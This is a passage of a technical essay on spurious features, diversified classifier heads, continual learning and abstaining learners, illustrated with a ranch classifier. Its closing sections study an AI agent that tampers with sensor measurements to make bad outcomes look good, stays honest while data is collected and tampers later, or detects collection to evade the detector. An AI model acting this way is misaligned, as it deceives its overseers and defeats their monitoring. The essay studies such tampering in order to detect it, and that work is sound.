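In spring, some camels wander onto grass and some cows onto sand. Diversification produces two heads, one of which classifies by background. The farmhand labels a camel on grass, which rules out the background head. The remaining head has classified every photograph correctly so far, but it may rely on the animal's body, the halter or a mixture of the two.

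The spring answer resolved one complete correlation but left another, between halters and camels. In autumn, the farmhand puts halters on some cows before the vet's visit. If the surviving head relies on halters, it confidently labels those cows "camel", and the system doesn't ask about them because no other head is left to disagree.

Lesort calls a feature like the halter a *local spurious feature*, because it predicts the label within one stage of the stream but not across the whole. To show that such features matter, he divided four image datasets into five stages with different classes. At each stage he trained a new linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, then froze the classifier too, so that nothing could be forgotten. The classifiers distinguished the classes within a stage well, but their accuracy fell considerably when all the classes were possible answers. Some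 loss is expected because this test is harder, but accuracy fell significantly less with a simpler method that only averaged the features of each class. Lesort concludes that the trained classifiers had relied on features that worked only within a stage. Pretraining did not prevent this, in contrast to the result with colored squares.

Training three heads in spring would not help, because the body and the halter agree on every photograph. DivDis would penalize the two correct heads by one bit for agreeing. Three heads can disagree in six patterns, but only two of these occur in spring. By default, ACE divides its bound equally among all six, so it would train the heads to produce four patterns that no photograph fits. The variant that pools the patterns should work better.

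Suppose the engineers have a good head for each feature, perhaps from a method that compares gradients. After the spring answer, the body head and the halter head are tied. If the engineers keep one at random, they have an even chance of discarding the right one. If they discard the body head, the farmhand's answer in autumn will eliminate the halter head and leave none. Retraining might recover the body head, but only if the engineers still have suitable photographs and the network still represents the body. Keeping both heads takes little memory and lets the engineers identify the right one after two questions.

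One answer could be enough to choose between the two remaining heads if it explained the label. The label "camel" alone fits both heads, but "camel, judging by its body" rules out the one that relies on the halter, even if nobody has noticed that halters predict the label. None of the three losses takes such an explanation as input, so a person would have to use it when inspecting the heads.

### Forgetting what people have answered

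*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) defines *catastrophic forgetting* as a substantial loss of earlier knowledge when a model learns new tasks. What the classifier learns from the farmhand's answers is especially vulnerable, because ordinary photographs don't reinforce it. Suppose the classifier learns from 20 answers about conflicting examples, then updates for a month on 30,000 photographs in which the features agree. It could then start relying on the background again. Lesort saw a similar instability in his fully correlated stream, where networks sometimes found a good solution and later lost it.

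The most thorough remedy is to train on all the earlier data along with the new. Even then, if the engineers mix the 20 answers with 30,000 ordinary photographs, only about 4% of batches of 64 will include any of the answers. A small random buffer is worse, because at a mix rate of 0.0001, a sample of 200 photographs has a 2% chance of containing any conflicting example. The engineers would therefore have to store the answers deliberately and replay them more often than random sampling would.

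Other methods prevent forgetting by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier data. Lesort warns that these weights may include ones that detect a spurious feature. In that case, the penalty preserves the network's reliance on that feature, which the network would have to forget to improve.

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, tested this on sequences of image-classification tasks. In one set of tasks, some classes appeared mostly in color and others mostly in gray. They measured a network's reliance on color by switching the images it classified correctly between color and gray and counting how many it then got wrong. When only the first of ten tasks had the correlation, its effect was still measurable after nine tasks without it, particularly in networks trained to preserve old knowledge. In sequences of five tasks,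 reliance on color in the last task grew with the number of earlier tasks that had the correlation.

Learning a new task with the correlation could also make a network start to rely on color in an old task where it had not done so before. This effect was stronger in networks that changed more freely, so adjusting the strength of the protection reduces one problem but worsens the other.

Lee, Jung and Moon proposed storing a sample of images balanced as evenly as possible across combinations of class and color, then retraining the last layer on it after the final task. The table shows their results for ten tasks with varying degrees of correlation, using 2,000 stored images. The second number in each pair is the share of correct answers that became wrong when the color was switched.

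| Training method | Accuracy / reliance on color | With balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 19.5% / 52.0% | 47.4% / 30.4% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 35.6% / 46.7% | 49.3% / 28.5% |
| Penalty on changing old predictions | 59.6% / 28.0% | 66.9% / 16.8% |
| Replay | 60.8% / 25.5% | 65.0% / 17.6% |

Balanced retraining reduced the reliance on color in every case but never removed it, perhaps because the earlier layers remained biased. It also slightly reduced accuracy on celebrity photographs, and it requires someone to label each stored image by the spurious feature as well as the class. On the ranch, a good pair of heads could supply those labels, since "camel" from the background head and "cow" from the animal head together identify a cow on sand. These experiments did not test balanced retraining with labels from the heads.

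Earlier training does not always strengthen a network's reliance on a shortcut. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, first trained networks on images without a shortcut, then on new classes, some of which carried a magenta patch. Covering the patch raised the accuracy of a network trained with replay from 60.1% to 67.6%, so the patch had been interfering with classification. Covering it lowered the accuracy of a network trained only on the second stage by 2 points. But the first stage contained no patch, so it could not have taught the network to rely on one, and the paper's text and table give conflicting comparisons of the final accuracies. This small test is therefore weak evidence either way.

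### Training on the system's own labels

A farmhand can label only a few photographs a day, so the engineers may want to use *self-training* for the rest, where the classifier labels new inputs and then trains on those labels. Self-training can reduce or increase reliance on a spurious feature, depending on the initial classifier.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a version that makes the classifier more confident on unlabeled inputs. Its loss is the average of $e^{-|t|}$, where *t* is the classifier's score and the sign of *t* is its answer. The method fixes the total length of the weights, so the classifier cannot gain confidence by scaling up every score.

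A simple ranch example shows why the start matters. As in the example for gradient diversity, the score is a weighted sum, here *uc* + *vs*, where *c* (camel or cow) and *s* (sand or grass) are each +1 or −1. The weights *u* and *v* are nonnegative, and $u^2 + v^2 = 1$. When the features agree, the size of the score is *u* + *v*. When they conflict, it is |*u* − *v*|. At a mix rate *r*, the loss is

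$$(1-r)\,e^{-(u+v)} + r\,e^{-|u-v|}.$$

At *r* = 0.5, the pure animal classifier and the pure background classifier both have a loss of 0.37, while an equal mixture has a loss of 0.62. Small training steps reduce the loss by moving the classifier away from the equal mixture, toward the feature it already weights more. A classifier that starts with *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.6 ends up using only the animal. With the weights swapped, it ends up using only the background.

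Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for linear classifiers whose spurious features are independent of the label in the unlabeled data. Self-training drives the spurious weights to zero if the initial classifier already gives substantial weight to the intended features, is fairly confident, and has scores that vary only a little with the spurious features. The intended features must also form well-separated groups without abrupt gaps in confidence. Chen and colleagues also give two counterexamples. If the classifier ignores the intended features, self-training makes it more confident by increasing its reliance on the spurious ones. The same can happen when most inputs already have extreme, correct scores, because those inputs then have little effect on training and a few uncertain inputs determine how the weights change.

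Their experiments with neural networks also showed how much depends on the start:

| Task | Accuracy before self-training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces: gender, with hair color as the shortcut | 81% | 88% |
| Colored digits, two groups | 94% | 96% |
| Colored digits, ten classes, color matching 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Colored digits, ten classes, color matching 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |

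Raising the source correlation by two percentage points turned a gain into a loss. In the test on faces, hair color and gender were completely correlated in the source, and self-training still helped. But the initial accuracy of 81% shows that the network was already using other features of the face. Ordinary training on images of cows and camels could easily produce a classifier that uses only the background, and self-training would then reinforce it. Daniels and colleagues likewise point out that the theory assumes the initial classifier favors the intended feature.

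The ranch example suggests another problem when conflicting examples are rare. At *r* = 0.1, even a classifier that uses only the animal can reduce its loss by adding some weight on the background, because this raises its confidence on the 90% of photographs where the features agree. The nearest minimum is at about *u* = 0.88 and *v* = 0.48. The classifier still labels cows on sand correctly, but the size of its score for them falls from 1 to about 0.39, so a smaller disturbance, such as a slight blur or an unusual camera angle, could make it mislabel them. The theorem does not cover this case because the background is not independent of the animal at that rate.

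A classifier can adapt to a slowly changing stream in small steps. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) found that for some changes this works better than adapting all at once. They trained a classifier to identify gender in American high school portraits from the early 20th century, and it was 75% accurate on portraits from around 1970. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy to 77%, while self-training on the intervening decades in order raised it to 84%. On digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the gradual method reached 87.9% and the direct one 33.0%.

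Kumar and colleagues then changed the intermediate sets of digits by gradually replacing upright digits with strongly rotated ones, instead of rotating every digit a little further each time. The gradual method scored 33.5%, essentially no better than the direct method. A drifting mix rate resembles this gradual replacement. The share of cows on sand may rise slowly, but each of those cows is fully on sand, so there are no intermediate photographs to help the classifier adapt from one case to the other.

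Errors can also compound. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst case in which a loss of 0.01 grows to 0.5 within 14 rounds of self-training, even with unlimited unlabeled data. They prove that the loss grows at most linearly if the distribution does not change, which would limit it to 0.15 after 14 rounds. A classifier updated nightly could go through 14 rounds in two weeks, so engineers need fresh human labels to check whether it is improving.

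### Actions that change the data

The continual learning experiments described so far use data fixed in advance, but on the ranch, the classifier's decisions affect the next day's photographs. The effects of this can only be inferred from examples, and they can be opposite to one another.

Suppose the camel pen has a sandy floor and the cow pen is grassy. Each night, 1% of the animals in either pen wander into the other. An accurate classifier sends them back in the morning, so the daily mix rate stays at 1%. A background classifier leaves them where it finds them. The share of animals on the wrong ground after *t* nights is then

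$$\tfrac12\left(1 - 0.98^{\,t}\right),$$

or about 23% after 30 nights. The worse classifier collects far more conflicting examples.

Those examples are useful if a person labels some of them. But if the engineers take the labels from the pen records, each misplaced cow is added to the data every day as a camel on sand. Background and recorded label are then perfectly correlated across the archive again, however many cows are in the wrong pen.

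Irreversible actions can remove the evidence. If the drone gives a fatal injection to each cow it finds on sand, later photographs will show fewer cows there, so the background will look more reliable in the remaining data. A cautious system could have a similar effect if it stopped flying over places where its heads disagreed. To limit these effects, the engineers could have a person label a random sample of photographs taken before the system acts, including some from places the system would not have chosen to visit.

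### What an update has to keep

An update rule for this setting would have to keep the current classifier, the hypotheses, the human answers and a sample of conflicting examples. The experiments above test parts of such a rule separately. The idea of combining those parts with diversified heads is an inference and has not been tested.

The rule should keep every head that no answer has contradicted, even if the system uses only one of them to act. It should also store the eliminated heads and the answers that eliminated them, in case the farmhand made a mistake. When the heads share a network, the engineers have to save a copy of the whole network. Otherwise later updates would change the features that a stored head receives, and the head would no longer represent the same hypothesis.

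Each answer should include the photograph, the person's label and any reason the person gave. The system must store these separately from its own predictions. Replaying the stored answers during every update makes forgetting less likely. Whatever training method they use, the engineers can also catch forgotten answers by testing the updated heads on all the stored answers before deployment. If a head now gets an old answer wrong, they can reject the update or ask the farmhand again.

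The stored sample should include ordinary photographs and conflicting examples of every kind found so far, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. The engineers can then set the mix rate of the unlabeled set even when the rate in the stream drifts. At 37 conflicting photographs a year, storing them is easy. But in spring, the sample would not include a cow with a halter. The system would therefore need to keep searching new photographs, including those on which all its current heads agree, for new kinds of conflict.

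## When someone chooses the unlabeled data

Whoever supplies the photographs may have an interest in the result, whereas a drought moves cows onto sand regardless of which classifier that helps. The ranch's engineers might accept uploads from strangers, buy a collection from a contractor, or record an AI agent at work. Strangers can add photographs to the unlabeled set but can't remove any, a contractor can leave photographs out before delivery, and an agent's behavior determines what there is to record.

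### Adding, filtering and producing data

| Who chooses | Can they hide conflicting examples? | Can they add misleading inputs? | What mix rates can they reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who adds inputs | Only by burying them among others | Yes | Close to 0 or 1, with enough additions |
| Collector who filters inputs | Yes, all of them | No, but a selection can mislead | Anything from 0 to 1, if the original has both agreeing and conflicting inputs |
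| Agent whose behavior produces the inputs | Yes, by causing none while someone is recording | Yes | Whatever its behavior produces |

An outsider can bury the conflicting examples without any skill by adding ordinary ones. Suppose the engineers have 100 photographs, 20 of them conflicting examples, and an outsider adds 300 ordinary pictures of camels on sand and cows on grass. The mix rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With a bound of 0.2, ACE now selects 80 photographs for disagreement, but correct heads would agree on 60 of them. To have a 95% chance of including a conflicting example, an engineer who labels photographs at random now needs 59 labels instead of 14.

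An outsider can do more harm by adding another feature on which the heads can disagree. Suppose he instead adds 50 camels on sand and 50 cows on grass, each with a bright sticker in one corner. The set now has 200 photographs and a mix rate of 0.1. A second head could copy the background head but reverse its answer wherever it detects a sticker. This head fits the source data, which contains no stickers. The disagreement is invented, as it was with the lens mark, but here someone has arranged it. The sticker head's mutual information with the background head is zero, compared with 0.53 bits for the animal head, so DivDis gives the sticker head a lower loss. D-BAT penalizes the sticker head on 100 photographs and the animal head on 180. ACE with a bound of 0.1 accepts either head.

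The sticker also makes active querying misleading, as the lens mark did, because the background head is right about every photograph on which the heads disagree. Random labels would be more useful here because both heads misclassify cows on sand. With 29 random labels, the engineers would have a 95% chance of including a photograph that shows neither head is good enough.

A filter can remove every conflicting example, which brings back the two-world argument. This can happen without malice, since a contractor might discard odd-looking photographs to improve quality. If the filter removes 90% of the conflicting examples and 1% of the rest, 100 photographs with a mix rate of 0.2 become about 81 with a mix rate of 0.025. From the delivered set alone, the engineers could not tell whether it had been filtered or collected where cows rarely stand on sand. They would have to look at unfiltered photographs,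 and a random sample of 14 would probably reveal the difference.

### A selection that favors one network

Whoever collects the unlabeled data can also decide which network succeeds. Benoit and colleagues showed this by constructing two unlabeled sets for the same training data, using the task from their agreement-score experiment. The intended labeling for that task puts airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one group, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in the other.

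The experiment compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with no special design for images, and a ResNet18, a convolutional network. Earlier work had searched for labelings, or ways of dividing the images in two, that a given network learns easily, and the researchers used a different one for each network. Each network learned its own labeling more readily than the other network's or the intended one, so these labelings could serve as shortcuts.

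The training set contained only the roughly 12,000 images on which both shortcuts gave the intended label. Ordinary training should then lead the MLP and the ResNet18 each to its own shortcut. The researchers selected two alternative unlabeled sets from the remaining images, each with about 24,000 images. In one set, the MLP's shortcut was wrong on every image and the ResNet18's was wrong on half. The other set reversed these proportions. They then ran D-BAT with each set.

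| Unlabeled set | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong, ResNet18's wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut always wrong, MLP's wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The pattern follows from D-BAT's dependence on the mix rate, since each network does well only when its shortcut is always wrong. Each unlabeled set has two mix rates, one for each shortcut, and which one matters depends on which shortcut the network tends to learn. An engineer who measured the rate for only one feature could therefore choose the wrong loss.

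The researchers also mixed the two sets in varying proportions. Accuracy changed steadily with the proportions, so a partial bias in the selection has a partial effect. The contrast was weaker when they repeated the experiment with a transformer in place of the MLP. The transformer scored 76.4% on the set that suited it and 68.1% on the other, while the ResNet18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%.

The test images came from the same selection as the unlabeled ones, so the test changed along with the training, and only the two networks within a row were tested on the same images. In the favorable cases, a model could also score well just by reversing the shortcut on images unlike the training ones. The MLP's score of 89.2% doesn't show that it would apply the intended division correctly to an unselected set of photographs.

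Benoit and colleagues describe the construction as a "white-box process (or attack)", meaning that whoever carries it out knows how the system works internally. They wanted to show that the best network depends on the data, not to imitate a dishonest supplier. Such a supplier would need to know the training data, the type of network, its preferred shortcut and the correct labels of the images, but would not need to alter any images, so checking them for manipulation would find nothing. The experiment covers only D-BAT. The researchers expect DivDis to behave similarly but found it hard to design a comparable test because its heads train together.

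### Refusing suspicious inputs

A system that may decline to answer can have guarantees even when someone else picks the inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves such a guarantee for inputs that arrive as a batch. The learner first trains a classifier *h* on *n* labeled examples from an ordinary distribution. An adversary who knows *h*, the training data and the algorithm then replaces any number of *n* fresh inputs with inputs of their choice. The learner sees the resulting unlabeled batch and decides which inputs to answer and which to refuse.

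Their algorithm, Rejectron, makes this decision in rounds:

1. Among the classifiers in a fixed class, find one, *c*, that agrees with *h* on the training inputs and disagrees with it on as many unrefused test inputs as possible.
2. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, refuse all inputs on which they differ and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with *h*.

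To find *c*, Rejectron maximizes

$$s(c) = D_{\text{test}}(c) - (n+1)\,D_{\text{train}}(c),$$

where the two *D* terms are the fractions of test and training inputs on which *c* and *h* disagree, counting only unrefused test inputs in the first. A single disagreement on a training input costs (*n* + 1)/*n*, more than disagreement on the whole test batch could gain, so the best *c* always fits the training data.

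This search is very similar to D-BAT's, but D-BAT keeps the second classifier as a possible interpretation of what the designers meant, while Rejectron uses it only to find inputs whose labels the training data doesn't determine.

That difference makes the proof short. The correct classifier is in the class and fits the training data. If *h* answered more than a fraction ε of the batch incorrectly, the correct classifier would disagree with it on those inputs, and Rejectron could not have stopped. Rejectron never refuses a training input, because *c* and *h* agree on all of them. It should rarely refuse fresh inputs from the same distribution either, because they resemble the training inputs.

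The last step works only for a limited class of classifiers. Its size enters through the *VC dimension* *d*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the adversary's batch and the refusal rate on the original, unaltered inputs are both at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

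With *d* = 10 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. Engineers can lower the limit on one rate by raising the limit on the other. With a million examples, they can lower the limit on errors to 1% if they accept up to 4.2% refusals, and to 0.1% if they accept up to 42%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better for some classes, because the sum of the two rates shrinks no faster than the square root of *d*/*n*.

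For a large neural network, the bound can exceed 100%, in which case it guarantees nothing. Rejectron would then abstain even on an ordinary image of a camel on sand, like a KWIK learner with too many hypotheses.

Rejectron behaves sensibly when the only classifiers are an animal classifier and a background classifier. Suppose *h* relies on the background, ε is 0.1, and 20 of 100 photographs are conflicting. The animal classifier disagrees with *h* on those 20, so Rejectron refuses them and answers the other 80 correctly. But it doesn't identify which concept the designers meant. If a desert farm sends only photographs of cows on sand, Rejectron refuses the entire batch. This still satisfies the theorem, which limits refusals only for inputs like those in the source data. A farmhand would have to label the refused animals.

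Burying the conflicting photographs also works against Rejectron. If an outsider adds 300 ordinary photographs, the 20 conflicting ones make up only 5% of the batch. This is below ε, so the algorithm stops at once and mislabels all 20. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the fraction of errors in the batch, and 5% is less than 10%.

Rejectron needs to see the whole batch because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten samples of eight lowercase letters. Half of one test set was barely altered copies of letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, which decides what to refuse without seeing the test set, accepted and misread these copies. The researchers' own simple method trained a model to distinguish training letters from test letters and refused inputs that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable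 threshold, this method had low rates of both error and refusal, and also handled a test set in which half of the letters were capitals.

The same method would presumably refuse to classify every photograph with the second camera's lens mark, even if the animal and background were ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against relying on refusals where a more diverse training sample is available, so a ranch that can photograph cows on sand should add those photographs to its training data.

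### When inputs arrive one at a time

A drone cannot wait for a batch of inputs before acting. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the problem in which the learner must respond to each input before seeing the next. In each round, an adversary either inserts an input of his choice or lets nature draw one from a fixed distribution. The learner answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and then receives the correct label. It is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on natural inputs. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, but the learner isn't told which inputs were inserted.

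The simplest example is a rule that labels a number between 0 and 1 according to whether it exceeds an unknown threshold. A learner that must always answer can be wrong every time, because the adversary keeps choosing numbers between the highest one known to be labeled 0 and the lowest one known to be labeled 1. A learner can avoid all mistakes by abstaining in this gap. The gap becomes less and less likely to contain the next natural input, so over *T* rounds the learner abstains needlessly at most about 2 log *T* times.

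Asking whenever hypotheses disagree is too cautious for most hypothesis classes. Suppose the inputs labeled 1 may form two separate intervals, but natural inputs rarely fall in the second. A learner that avoids all risk has to abstain almost everywhere, because the second interval could be anywhere. It would do better to guess sometimes and learn from its mistakes.

Goel and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts a label only when a mistake would greatly reduce its uncertainty. It measures its uncertainty by the probability that *k* natural inputs, drawn at random, could still have any combination of labels. For each new input, it calculates what this probability would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both values are at least 60% of the current probability, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so a wrong prediction always reduces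 the uncertainty by at least 40%. It starts with *k* equal to the VC dimension and lowers *k* as the uncertainty falls.

The expected number of mistakes is at most *d*² log *T*, and the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 6*d*, however many inputs the adversary inserts. With *d* = 2 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 55 mistakes and 12 needless abstentions. That would be excellent for a drone that sorts animals into pens, but 55 mistakes are far too many for one that gives injections that kill cows.

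The algorithm also has to know the distribution of natural inputs, which the ranch's engineers don't. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, remove this requirement and find that it has a price. They construct a class with a VC dimension of only 1 in which, for any α between 0 and 1, every learner faces some adversary that causes it either at least

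$$\frac{T^{\alpha}}{32}\ \text{mistakes} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{T^{1-\alpha}}{2}\ \text{needless abstentions}$$

on average. For a million rounds and α = 1/3, these are about 3 mistakes and 5,000 abstentions. A learner that always keeps its expected mistakes below 3 must therefore sometimes refuse at least 5,000 natural inputs.

The AbstainBoost algorithm combines many weak learners that estimate the uncertainty from past inputs. Over *T* rounds, for α up to 1/3, its mistakes grow no faster than *T*^(3α), and its needless abstentions grow no faster than *T*^(1−α) times a factor that depends on *d* and log *T*. If α is strictly between 0 and 1/3, both approach zero as a share of the rounds as *T* grows. But at a million rounds, the logarithmic part of that factor is about 80, so the limit on needless abstentions is close to or above the number of rounds. The result shows that learning is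 possible in principle, but it doesn't show that a drone could use the algorithm.

It also assumes that the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. If the adversary reacts to the learner, Yu and Blanchard have guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. They leave the general case open, and that case includes someone who watches when the drone requests help and adjusts his uploads accordingly.

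The theorems on batches and on single inputs protect against inputs that someone adds but not against inputs that someone withholds, which matters when the correlation is complete. In the sequential setting, an adversary who inserts a cow on sand gives the learner a chance to obtain its label. If only the animal and background classifiers are possible, that label shows which one is correct, so an adversary who wants the learner to keep the background classifier does better by inserting nothing. Similarly, Rejectron can refuse to classify a cow on sand only if the photograph is in the batch it examines. If a contractor removes such photographs and the engineers keep the resulting classifier for later use, the guarantee does not cover the photographs of cows it classifies then.

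All of these results also require the correct rule to stay the same and to belong to the chosen class. Inserted inputs can be strange as long as their labels are right. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider mislabeled data. They show that if even the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to η, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals will both stay below roughly √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 0.02.

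### An agent that produces the data

Suppose an AI agent guards a valuable object while cameras and other sensors monitor it. Engineers train a classifier on the sensor readings to detect whether the object is safe, but it might learn only to detect whether the readings look safe. *Measurement tampering* occurs when the agent alters the measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. The true outcome is the intended feature, and the measured outcome is the spurious one. Each time the agent tampers, it creates a conflicting example.

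In 2023, Roger and colleagues published a benchmark for detecting such tampering. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to two of its datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. In the trusted cases, the measurements are always accurate, so the true and reported outcomes are completely correlated. The untrusted cases are harder, and the agent may have tampered with the measurements. About 10% of the untrusted cases are fake positives, where the measurements report success despite a bad outcome. The task is to tell fake positives from real ones.

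In this benchmark, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the measurements can be positive when the truth is negative, but not the reverse. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE for only that pattern of disagreement, with a bound of 0.1. This asymmetry also replaces the labels usually needed to choose a head, because wherever the heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome should follow the truth.

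In the ranch example, unlabeled data with camels on grass but no cows on sand still allowed a wrong classifier. Here, the missing combination is a good outcome that looks bad, and its absence does no harm as long as it never occurs in use either. But this asymmetry depends on how the agent behaves, and it might not hold. A broken sensor might report a loss when the object is safe, or an agent might have a reason to make a good outcome look bad. In those cases, the head that predicts a bad outcome would be wrong.

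The researchers scored each method by how often it would rank a real positive above a fake one, averaged over eight runs. They compared ACE and DivDis with three other methods:

- One learns to recognize good outcomes from the trusted cases alone.
- One predicts whether all the measurements will be positive.
- One looks for evidence of tampering by learning to distinguish untrusted cases with contradictory measurements from trusted cases.

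Looking for evidence of tampering worked best, with scores of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that method on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE scored below it but well above the two simpler methods. DivDis also beat the simpler methods on both datasets but did worse than ACE, particularly on Generated Stories.

The winning method depends on failed attempts at tampering. If an agent alters two sensors but misses a third, their reports contradict each other, and a detector can learn from the contradiction. ACE uses no measurements from untrusted cases, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it may help with agents that leave no trace of failed attempts. ACE may still depend on those measurements indirectly, because the benchmark has methods build on a model that has already learned to predict measurements, apparently including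 untrusted ones. Their suggestion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the cases are fixed and no agent in them changes its behavior in response to ACE.

An agent that did respond could control the mix rate. With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects 100 of every 1,000 untrusted cases. At the benchmark's rate, nearly all 100 could be fake positives. If the agent tampered in only 1% of cases, at least 90 of the 100 would be cases on which the correct heads agree. The engineers could lower the bound if they knew the mix rate, but they would have to estimate a rate that the agent controls. However, an agent that tampered less often would conceal fewer failures.

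### Tampering after collection

An agent could also behave honestly while the engineers collect data, then tamper later. The unlabeled set would then contain no conflicting examples, so by the two-world argument no algorithm could use it to produce a detector guaranteed to catch the later tampering.

ACE would still train two heads to disagree on a tenth of the cases, but they might differ only about difficulty. Engineers relying on the asymmetry would then pick the head that predicts a bad outcome as the one that follows the truth, when that head had only learned to reject difficult cases. If a person inspected the flagged cases and found every outcome to be good, the engineers would know that this detector was useless, but not whether the agent was honest or waiting.

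Engineers could stage tampering themselves, for example by covering a camera while they remove the object. This gives them conflicting examples with known labels and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But the examples include only the tampering methods the engineers think of, and a head may learn to recognize a covered camera instead of a missing object. An agent that altered the recording would then go undetected.

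They could also keep collecting data after deployment and check some outcomes without using the measurements. As with the drone's photographs, randomly checking 1% of cases would miss about 99 acts of tampering before catching one, so it would offer little protection if the first theft is the one that matters.

The most useful precaution may be to prevent the agent from knowing when data is being collected. It would then have to tamper at the same rate during collection as afterward. If the engineers collect 3,000 cases, an agent that tampers in one case per thousand has only a 5% chance of leaving no example of tampering in the data. Three examples in 3,000 are far too few for ACE with a bound of 0.1, so the engineers would still need direct checks or a good anomaly detector to find them. And if the agent can recognize collection from some detail of its surroundings, it can still keep every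 example out of the data.
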